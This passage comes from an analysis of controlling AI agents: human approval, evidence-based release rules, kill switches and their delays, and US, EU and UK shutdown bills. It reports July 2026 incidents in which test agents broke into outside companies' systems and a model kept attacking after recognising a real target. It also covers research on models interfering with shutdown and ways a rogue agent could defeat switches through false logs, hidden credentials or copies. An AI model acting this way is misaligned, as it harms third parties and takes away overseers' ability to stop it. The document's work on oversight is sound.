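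The two sets of results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of actions. Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, whereas 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rate on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. Without that sentence, stronger models and more background information did not consistently improve the results.

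When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Writing the limits down takes little effort, and companies should do it whatever kind of reviewer they use.

An AI screener lacks the knowledge from outside the system that a careful person might bring. It also means relying on a model to judge a model, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That is good advice for someone reviewing one important change, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that a person who has just clicked through 50 prompts won't review it as carefully.

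### Requiring evidence instead of judgement

The institutional attestation model of Salfeld-Nebgen takes much of the decision away from reviewers, human or AI. Separate authorities each confirm one fact, and a fixed rule decides whether the facts are sufficient. One example is an agent that wants to release a new version of a program to customers:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
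2. The agent collects signed statements from three services. One reports the results of automated tests, another the outcome of code review, and the third any security flaws.
3. The hub checks every signature and expiry time, and confirms that each statement carries the right identifier and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies the rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved it with no comments left unresolved, and the scan must show no serious flaws.
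5. If the evidence meets the rule, the hub releases the program or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent can pass on the statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't hold the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse earlier test results, because they have a different identifier. The rule works the same way at any hour and after any number of requests.

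For the invoice agent, a company register could confirm that the supplier still trades, and the warehouse could confirm that the goods arrived.

Hossain and colleagues' experiments give some support to this approach. Alongside their screens, they built a monitor that records which data each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. It does this without relying on a person or an AI model to decide. In 120 attack runs with one agent, the monitor cut harmful effects from 52 to 6, and with another agent from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

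This approach is less flexible because someone has to write the rule in advance, and an unusual but sensible payment will fail if the evidence doesn't fit. A fact can also change between the check and the action, so each statement has to expire quickly. Nobody asks whether releasing the program today is a good idea. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests adding human review for unusual patterns, and illustrates the model with a working prototype but doesn't measure how many bad actions it stops.

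The evidence also depends partly on human judgement, because two people must still approve the code. They could approve it as carelessly as anyone else, but they are reviewing finished work, which is closer to the plans that Claude Code's users often reject than to the commands those users approve with little scrutiny.

### When the reviewer could not have refused

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every held payment, and the company assigns one reviewer instead of five to the queue of 200 payments an hour. She has 18 seconds for each payment. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent about that long on each request when given the short description, and they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. If she spends the full 90 seconds on each payment, she gets through 40 an hour and leaves 160 suppliers waiting.

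A reviewer approves a payment to a fraudster. The log records her name, the time and the exact payment, so the company can say that it followed the law. She was free to refuse the payment, but a staffing decision had left her with no practical way to examine every payment, and the log doesn't record that decision.

Reviewers can fail to stop bad actions even when they have enough time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. One person interviewed for the study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the person could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. Reviewers also can't reliably stop bad actions if the screen hides an action's effect, or if a manager overrules every refusal that delays a customer.

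According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence, training and authority to step in. But Article 14 of the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may face, so the night-shift reviewer could have all three and still have only 18 seconds for each decision.

The problem is older than AI agents. In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people were mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for harm from the algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

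A law on agents could require the same evidence. A company could plant harmless test requests in its real queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, and report how many its reviewers caught at normal staffing levels. If they caught only 14%, the company would have to slow the agent down, hire more people or stop counting approval as a safeguard. If it did none of these, it should bear the blame for the next bad payment, regardless of who approved it.

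## Whether a kill switch stops the harm in time

If a bad payment gets past both the kernel and the reviewer, the company has to stop the agent before it makes more. Someone must notice the problem, decide to act, and press a switch that stops the right part of the system.

### What there is to stop

Feldgoise and colleagues describe a kill switch by its level, owner and action. The level is the layer of technology where the switch works, from hardware up to software and the network. The owner is whoever has the technical means to carry out an order to use the switch, and may be neither the agent's developer nor its user. The action is what the owner does, which can be narrow or broad.

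Suppose the company rents the invoice agent's model from an AI developer and runs the agent on a cloud server. It then has six things to stop, and several of them have different owners:

| What to stop | Who can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The AI developer | Steps the agent has already planned |
| The agent's process | The company | Queued payments, and work it gave to other agents |
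| Its credentials | The company or the bank | Instructions the bank has already accepted |
| Its queued commands | Whoever runs each queue | The agent, which can submit them again |
| Its network access | The company or the cloud provider | Work on the same machine, and payments scheduled at the bank |
| Its hardware | The data centre operator | Copies of the agent on other machines |

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials find the least disruptive action that would halt the incident, identify who is responsible for it and how to reach them, and then verify that it worked. For one known agent, a company can plan these steps in advance, including the phone number of the bank's fraud desk. If an agent has left its test environment without the operator's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect people to need several broader switches and more coordination.

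Colgan and colleagues list six options for dealing with a rogue system, in order of escalation: monitoring it, voluntarily cancelling its credentials or network access, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting grid power. They explain why each might fail. The agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on machines the developer doesn't control. Even cutting the power may not work, because backup supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so there are more and smaller places to search.

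Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause several of the six rungs to fail at once. If it feeds its operator false logs, nobody uses any of them. The chance of all six failing together could therefore be much higher than one in a million, which is what it would be if each failed one time in ten, independently of the others.

### Which payments still go out

At 14:00 the finance manager learns that the invoice agent is paying a fraudster. Four of its payments are at different stages, and the result depends on which switch the manager uses:

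| Payment | End the process | Cancel the credentials | Cancel the credentials and recall queued orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000, drafted but not submitted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| $4,800, waiting for a colleague's approval | Goes out if approved | Stopped | Stopped |
| $9,000, accepted by the bank for 17:00 | Goes out | Goes out | Stopped |
| $800, sent instantly at 13:59 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
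| **Most that can still reach the fraudster** | **$14,600** | **$9,800** | **$800** |

Ending the agent's process is the least effective way to stop these payments. The kernel is a separate program, so it can still send the $4,800 when the colleague approves it. The bank will send the $9,000 even after cancelling the agent's credentials, because they were valid when it accepted the order. To stop that payment, someone must call the bank before 17:00.

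A kill switch can't recover the $800. Under EU rules, an instant payment in euros has to reach the other account within ten seconds. Most suppliers wouldn't mind being paid at five o'clock, so a company could keep its agent from using instant payments. That would give the manager three hours to act instead of none.

### Counting the actions before the stop

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops depends on three delays:

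actions = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

If an agent takes five actions a second and people need ten minutes to notice a problem, it will have taken 3,000 actions by then. It takes another 1,500 if the person on call needs five minutes to decide whether to stop it, and 50 more if the switch needs ten seconds to work. An instant switch would prevent only 50 of these 4,550 actions, while noticing the problem in half the time would prevent 1,500.

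The invoice agent is slower, at 40 payments an hour, so it would make about ten payments during the same delays. But if the company first sees the fraud on the next morning's bank statement, the agent could have made several hundred by then.

A liveness token limits the third delay, because once the Authority stops renewing it, it expires whether or not the shutdown order ever arrives. Suppose the agent takes five actions a second and gets a new token only when the old one runs out:

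| Token lifetime | Most actions after renewals stop | Average | Renewals per second for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 750 | 33 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 150 | 167 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 25 | 1,000 |

The shortest token lifetime stops an agent soonest, but an 11-second outage at the Authority would make all 10,000 agents lose their tokens. One minute seems a reasonable compromise for paying invoices.

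Tokens do little to shorten the first delay. The next attestation check may reveal tampering with the kernel, but an agent whose software is intact will pass every check even while it pays a fraudster. Periodic authorisation is better understood as a kill switch that works by default, since the agent stops unless people act to keep it running, although *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) presents it as an alternative to a kill switch.

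### Emergency stops in factories

Machine designers have dealt with these delays for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, each of which has a counterpart for the invoice agent:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once. The company would end the agent's process and cancel its credentials, even halfway through a payment.
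- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. The system would finish recording the current payment before cancelling the credentials.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. The agent would pause and keep its credentials.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Both rules suit agents. An emergency stop should not leave an agent paused with working credentials, so AIGA's restricted mode, which resembles category 2, is better kept for minor faults.

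Choosing between an immediate stop and a controlled stop is harder. An immediate stop might leave a payment completed at the bank but unrecorded at the company, so that someone pays it again the next day. A controlled stop avoids this but gives a misbehaving agent a few more seconds to act. The kernel should therefore handle the cleanup, with a short deadline and no involvement from the agent.

Factory engineers also account for the time a machine takes to stop. Under another standard, ISO 13855, they multiply that time by the speed of an approaching person and add an allowance. The result is the minimum distance between the danger and a light curtain, a sensor that stops the machine when someone crosses it. A company could set spending limits in a similar way. If it can bear a loss of $10,000 and needs 15 minutes to notice and stop a fault, the kernel should let the agent spend no more than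 $40,000 an hour.

A factory press is usually harmless once it stops, but an AI agent may still cause harm after its own machine is off. It may already have copied itself to other computers or made lasting changes in other people's systems.

### Knight Capital and the kill function in trading

Trading programs are more similar to AI agents, because they act quickly on systems that belong to others. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update led the US trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or about $10 million a minute.

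Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. Knight would have lost much less money if staff had stopped the system before looking for the cause.

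Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also know which algorithm sent each order, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Other controls, such as limits on price and size, apply before an order is sent. If a trading strategy repeats itself too often, the system must disable it until a person turns it back on. If Knight had received an alert after five seconds and stopped trading a minute later, it would have lost about $11 million at its average rate of loss.

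The kill function in trading cancels orders that are still waiting but does not reverse completed trades. A company that runs an AI agent should similarly know where the agent's queued commands are and be able to cancel them all. Limits set in advance, as in trading, also apply to agents and probably matter more than the kill switch.

AI agents are also harder to stop than automated trading systems. Orders to an exchange have a standard form and pass through a few known venues, while an agent may use a mailbox, a database and a dozen websites in one afternoon. Some of an agent's mistakes are also harder to undo. A trading firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a loss, but a company can't make a bid confidential again after a competitor has read it.

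### The July 2026 incidents

The companies' own accounts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents give an unusually detailed record of how long it took people to notice. The dates below are mostly from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI staff notice unusual activity after an outage and open a security incident |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
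| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent it cannot identify |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to further activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
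| 23 July | OpenAI reports that all work involving the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model running and shuts it down |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine signals, flagged it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on the incident, credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies were in contact. Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's kill switch because it didn't know whose agent it was, but it could still cut off the agent's access.

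By 20 July, OpenAI's switch could no longer have helped Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier. Center for Data Innovation uses the delay to argue that a switch doesn't help until someone identifies the responsible system. Its essay puts the delay at four days because it dates the agents' access to 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were inside the production systems by 11 July, so the delay was about nine days, which strengthens the essay's argument.

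A switch could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had used it on 5 July. Its staff rebuilt the affected system instead, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Stopping every test run until someone could explain the activity would have delayed some of OpenAI's research but probably prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company now plans to define which signals staff must escalate and who may pause or end a run.

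The second delay is easier to measure. It lasted five hours and 34 minutes, from the alert on 19 July to the first stopped runs, and in that time agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems. The real pace was probably much slower than five actions a second. Fortune (2026) reports about 17,600 actions in the whole attack on Hugging Face, most of which failed. Over four days, that is one every 20 seconds. At that pace, the delay allowed about a thousand more actions, whereas an agent taking five actions a second would have taken about 100,000.

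Even after the runs stopped, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and the company had to rebuild parts of its systems. If the responders had missed one account, another agent might have used it.

Anthropic's delay was much longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything.

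A kill switch could have helped only while the runs were in progress, but nobody was watching them live. In one incident, the model recognised that its target was real and stopped by itself. In another, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised the same thing in all four of its runs but kept going.

The third incident shows that harm can continue after the agent's process ends. A model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it. Ending the model's run a minute after publication would have left the package online. As at Hugging Face, the owner of the affected system could take a step, in this case removing the package, that the agent's owner could not.

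Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given a Meta model internet access. Irregular, which also ran the tests in Anthropic's case, said the problem was the same in both cases. Meta was still investigating, and two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's systems could detect such behaviour in real time. That is the right question, because a developer can easily stop a test run once it knows there is a reason to.

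### Models that interfere with the switch

In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, most of the delay came before anyone gave an order to stop. A model might also interfere with the order. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested 13 models and found that the rate at which they interfered with a shutdown ranged from almost zero to 97%, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

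Researchers disagree about why the models interfered with shutdown. The models were told both to finish tasks and to allow a shutdown, and these instructions can conflict. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and found that the interference disappeared when the prompt gave priority to the shutdown. Palisade's later results suggest that confusion is only part of the explanation, since some models interfered even when expressly instructed not to. All these models are more than a year old, so their rates of interference are a poor guide to how current models behave.

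Palisade's tests also put the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach, so the results are less relevant to a switch the model can't reach, such as the bank's power to cancel the invoice agent's credentials. Even that kind of switch may not stop agents that copy themselves or hide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

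### Stopping a system that others rely on

People hesitate to press a switch if pressing it does damage. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for the disruption a shutdown could cause. A shutdown could even hamper the people handling the incident. Hugging Face, for example, detected and analysed its intruder largely with AI. If a broad shutdown had included the models it used, its staff would have had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events with much less help.

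A milder response makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Suppose an alarm suggests that the invoice agent is paying fraudsters, and the company needs an hour to find out. It has three choices:

- Leaving the agent running costs nothing if the alarm is false and $100,000 if it is real.
- Stopping the agent costs $20,000 in late deliveries either way, and prevents the fraud.
- Holding only payments above $1,000 costs $5,000 in delays, and lets $30,000 through if the alarm is real.

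If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real, ignoring it costs $10,000 on average, shutting the agent down costs $20,000, and holding the large payments costs $8,000. Holding the large payments is therefore the best choice, and it remains so for any chance between about 7% and 50%. Without that option, the company should ignore every alarm with less than a 20% chance of being real, including this one. Early warnings are often in that range, as OpenAI's may have been on 5 July.

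Throttling an agent, or slowing it down, also gives people more time to respond. Cutting its rate from five actions a second to one a minute reduces the actions it can take during a ten-minute investigation from 3,000 to ten. But an agent can delete a database with a single action, which throttling doesn't prevent, so the kernel should hold irreversible actions while it slows the rest.

Some work can't wait an hour, so a company that depends on its agent needs a fallback, such as an older program or clerks who pay the most urgent bills by hand. A second agent can serve as the fallback only if it runs on another developer's model. The US government's order in June took two of Anthropic's models offline at once, so a company using one as the backup for the other would have lost both.

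## Who may order a shutdown

The US Department of Commerce issued the June order against Anthropic by letter. Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems, so the department apparently relied on export rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

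Export controls may not cover the use of Anthropic's models over the internet. Customers send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The controls haven't traditionally applied to American software that foreigners use this way. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government might instead treat each dangerous answer as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this probably wouldn't give the order a legal basis, because the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and didn't mention individual answers.

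The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The government said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. No independent body had to decide who was right before the models went offline.

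The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*. By then the order had hurt the people who use such models to defend networks, as the think tank CEPA points out. Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

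### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop its model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

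Ted Lieu's office adds throttling to this list in its summary of the bill. Under the bill itself, the Secretary only has to consider requiring throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling one capability or moving services to an older version of the model.

The rules cover a company only if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects the revenue condition to limit the bill to major developers and system builders. A company that only runs an invoice agent would have no duties, but the developer of the agent's model probably would.

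The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
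- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need the agreement of either. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force during this time and has no expiry date. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals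 court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The court could suspend the order while it hears the case, but the bill doesn't require it to.

A company that violates the law faces a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue, so each day of defiance would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay. The Attorney General can also sue for a court order, and defying a judge would have much more serious consequences.

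The rules on whether the switch works are weaker. A technical defect isn't a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Because the bill doesn't require drills, a company might discover during an emergency that its switch fails and repair it three weeks later without violating the bill. The government would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could therefore arrive up to three months after the deadline for the mandatory rules. The bill also doesn't expressly require that the model be unable to alter the switch. A regulator could reasonably add that requirement, since a company hardly "maintains" a capability that its own model can remove.

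Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so its deadline would have been 4 August. It had stopped the last known version of the model by 29 July, before that deadline. The emergency power is therefore most useful when a company refuses to act or when the government learns of the danger from someone else.

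### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

The bill may not apply to either of the cases its sponsors cite, the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's two models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the exclusion for testing. OpenAI said its agents were in an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Supporters of the bill could reply that a model breaking into another company's servers has left the test, and that the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. That is the more sensible reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it. OpenAI could accept that the environment was not controlled and still argue that the whole episode was structured testing.

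The conditions on companies create a second difficulty. The agents used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), as cited by Broadband Breakfast. An unreleased model earns nothing, so the bill would not apply to OpenAI in this case if a company must earn $500 million from the same model that caused the incident.

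That reading would also exempt every new model at first. A model released in January 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so it could not bring its developer under the bill until January 2028, when the company might already have replaced it. A court would probably look for a more useful reading, such as one in which a company qualifies through the models it already sells and its duties then extend to any other model that cost more than $100 million. The text allows this reading, but Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence.

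In Anthropic's case, the government was concerned about what users might do with a model after getting past its safeguards. A model that helps them could be acting against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of lost control. But the evidence came from a tester, so the exclusion might apply again. If nobody outside a test has yet got past the safeguards, no incident has occurred and the Secretary has no power to order a stop. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in its list of measures that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have ready.

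Meanwhile, the definitions cover some very minor events. They set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage only for incidents of unintended harm. A coding agent that hides a failed test from a monitoring program has concealed an action, even if the only result is a broken web page. If agents did this once in a million sessions, a company with 100 million sessions a day would have 100 covered incidents a day. It would have to report only those it became aware of, so a company that monitored its agents less closely would have less to report.

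The testing exclusion should end when an agent affects anyone outside the test, and the emergency power should require serious harm or a credible risk of it. Minor concealment could still go into a periodic report.

### What $100 million of computing buys

Laws on advanced AI often use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, with 10²⁶ as a common threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act uses dollars instead. To compare the two, one needs the speed of a chip, the share of that speed a training run achieves, and the price of an hour:

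cost = operations ÷ (speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour

An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. Assume that a run achieves 40% of that and a chip costs $2.50 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $174 million. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Speed per second | Utilisation | Price per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations for $100 million |
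|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 30% | $4.00 | $370 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 40% | $2.50 | $174 million | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10¹⁵, using 8-bit numbers | 40% | $2.50 | $87 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, none of those models would reach the bill's $100 million threshold. Under those in the middle row, the bill would cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $139 million, but not one trained with 5 × 10²⁵, which would cost $87 million. The bill could therefore exclude some of the world's most capable models, perhaps including one that its sponsors cite.

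Whether a model meets the threshold can depend on what "developed" means. If a company spends $60 million on the final training run and $200 million on the experiments that led to it, the model is far below the threshold if only the final run counts, and far above it if the experiments count too. The bill also doesn't specify the date of the "prevailing" price. If it means the price at the time the law is applied, a model could fall outside the law when cloud computing gets cheaper, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

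The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering what the models can do and the burden on small companies. That could correct a bad threshold, but it would also let the official who gives the orders decide who must comply. A better rule would cover any model that either exceeds the spending threshold or shows specified dangerous abilities in an independent test.

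### Weights that are already public

A developer can shut down a model on its own servers. But if it has published the weights and 10,000 people have downloaded them, an order to the developer stops none of their copies. As adakonig notes, a central server has an owner to call, but open weights do not.

The Secretary could still order the company to stop its own hosted service, and perhaps to take down the download page. The Secretary would need separate orders for other companies that host the model, and only those that meet the revenue condition would have to obey. A developer that only offers downloads may not be covered, because downloading is not clearly similar to a hosted service.

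A strict reading is worse for a company that offers both. The company must be able to "shut down such technology", which it can no longer do after releasing the weights, so the bill could amount to a ban on releasing them. The sponsors probably don't intend this. In an August interview, Lieu said the bill was urgent because of hacks by "closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights to themselves (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When updating the definitions, the Secretary must also consider how companies make weights available, which leaves room for an exemption.

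Controls built into chips could also stop models whose weights are public. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop a downloaded model even if its operator refused to cooperate, provided the model ran on such a chip. The proposal would not affect the millions of ordinary chips already in use, and whoever issued the authorisations could switch off much more than AI agents.

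### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a separate bill called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he sought unanimous consent to advance it in September and failed. A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure is little evidence of how a majority would vote. On 24 September, Representative Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name. Kean's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as requiring developers to install an emergency kill switch. Lieu and Moran's bill also gives the government power to order the use of such a switch.

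Later proposals are broader. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would keep more protective state laws. Trahan's revised version, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

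Blocking a release has an advantage over shutting a model down later, because no hospital depends on the model yet. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because that model was still in testing. The German broadcaster DW makes the same point about the companies' voluntary commitments to checks before release. Evaluators inside the company might have helped if they had seen the warning signs on 5 July and had the authority to pause the run.

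Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu joins the leadership of the Democratic majority in January and could reintroduce the bill if it lapses.

### California, the UK and the EU

California nearly enacted a shutdown law, SB 1047, in 2024. Before starting to train a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and every modified version under the developer's control. A developer that had published its weights would not have had to stop other people's copies. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of such a model.

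The bill covered only models that took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, so it would not have covered several of Anthropic's 2026 models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his reasons, which looks stronger now than it did then, was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence while smaller ones proved just as dangerous.

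California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but imposes no shutdown duty. The state addressed shutdown again in an order on 18 September 2026 and in recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations aren't binding, and restoring SB 1047's duty on private developers would require a new statute. Hale reported that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch outright in September.

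The European Commission already has a related power. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one from the EU market. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which the American bill's top penalty would reach in 75 days. The EU also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Training at that threshold costs about $17 million, based on the middle row of the table above.

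But the Commission's power covers only what companies offer on the European market, and it doesn't require them to build a kill switch. Withdrawing a model from that market would not stop an agent running in Texas. The AI Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, much as the American bill excludes structured testing. The European exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the Act applies once an agent reaches somebody else's servers. Article 14 separately requires a stop button for high-risk systems, but it doesn't give the Commission control of that button.

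| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June export order | Department of Commerce | Lifted on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Requires developers to have a switch | Blocked in the Senate in September; House bill introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models | Proposals; none is law |
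| California SB 1047 | The developer; the state could ask a court to intervene | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, within the EU market | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| UK kill switch | Nobody | Rejected by the government in September |

### Who should hold the power

When one agent misbehaves, its operator is the best first choice to order a shutdown. The operator can stop that agent without affecting anyone else's, and usually knows what the agent was supposed to do. Axios describes a commercial tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. But an operator can't fix a fault in the underlying model, and may not learn that other customers have the same problem.

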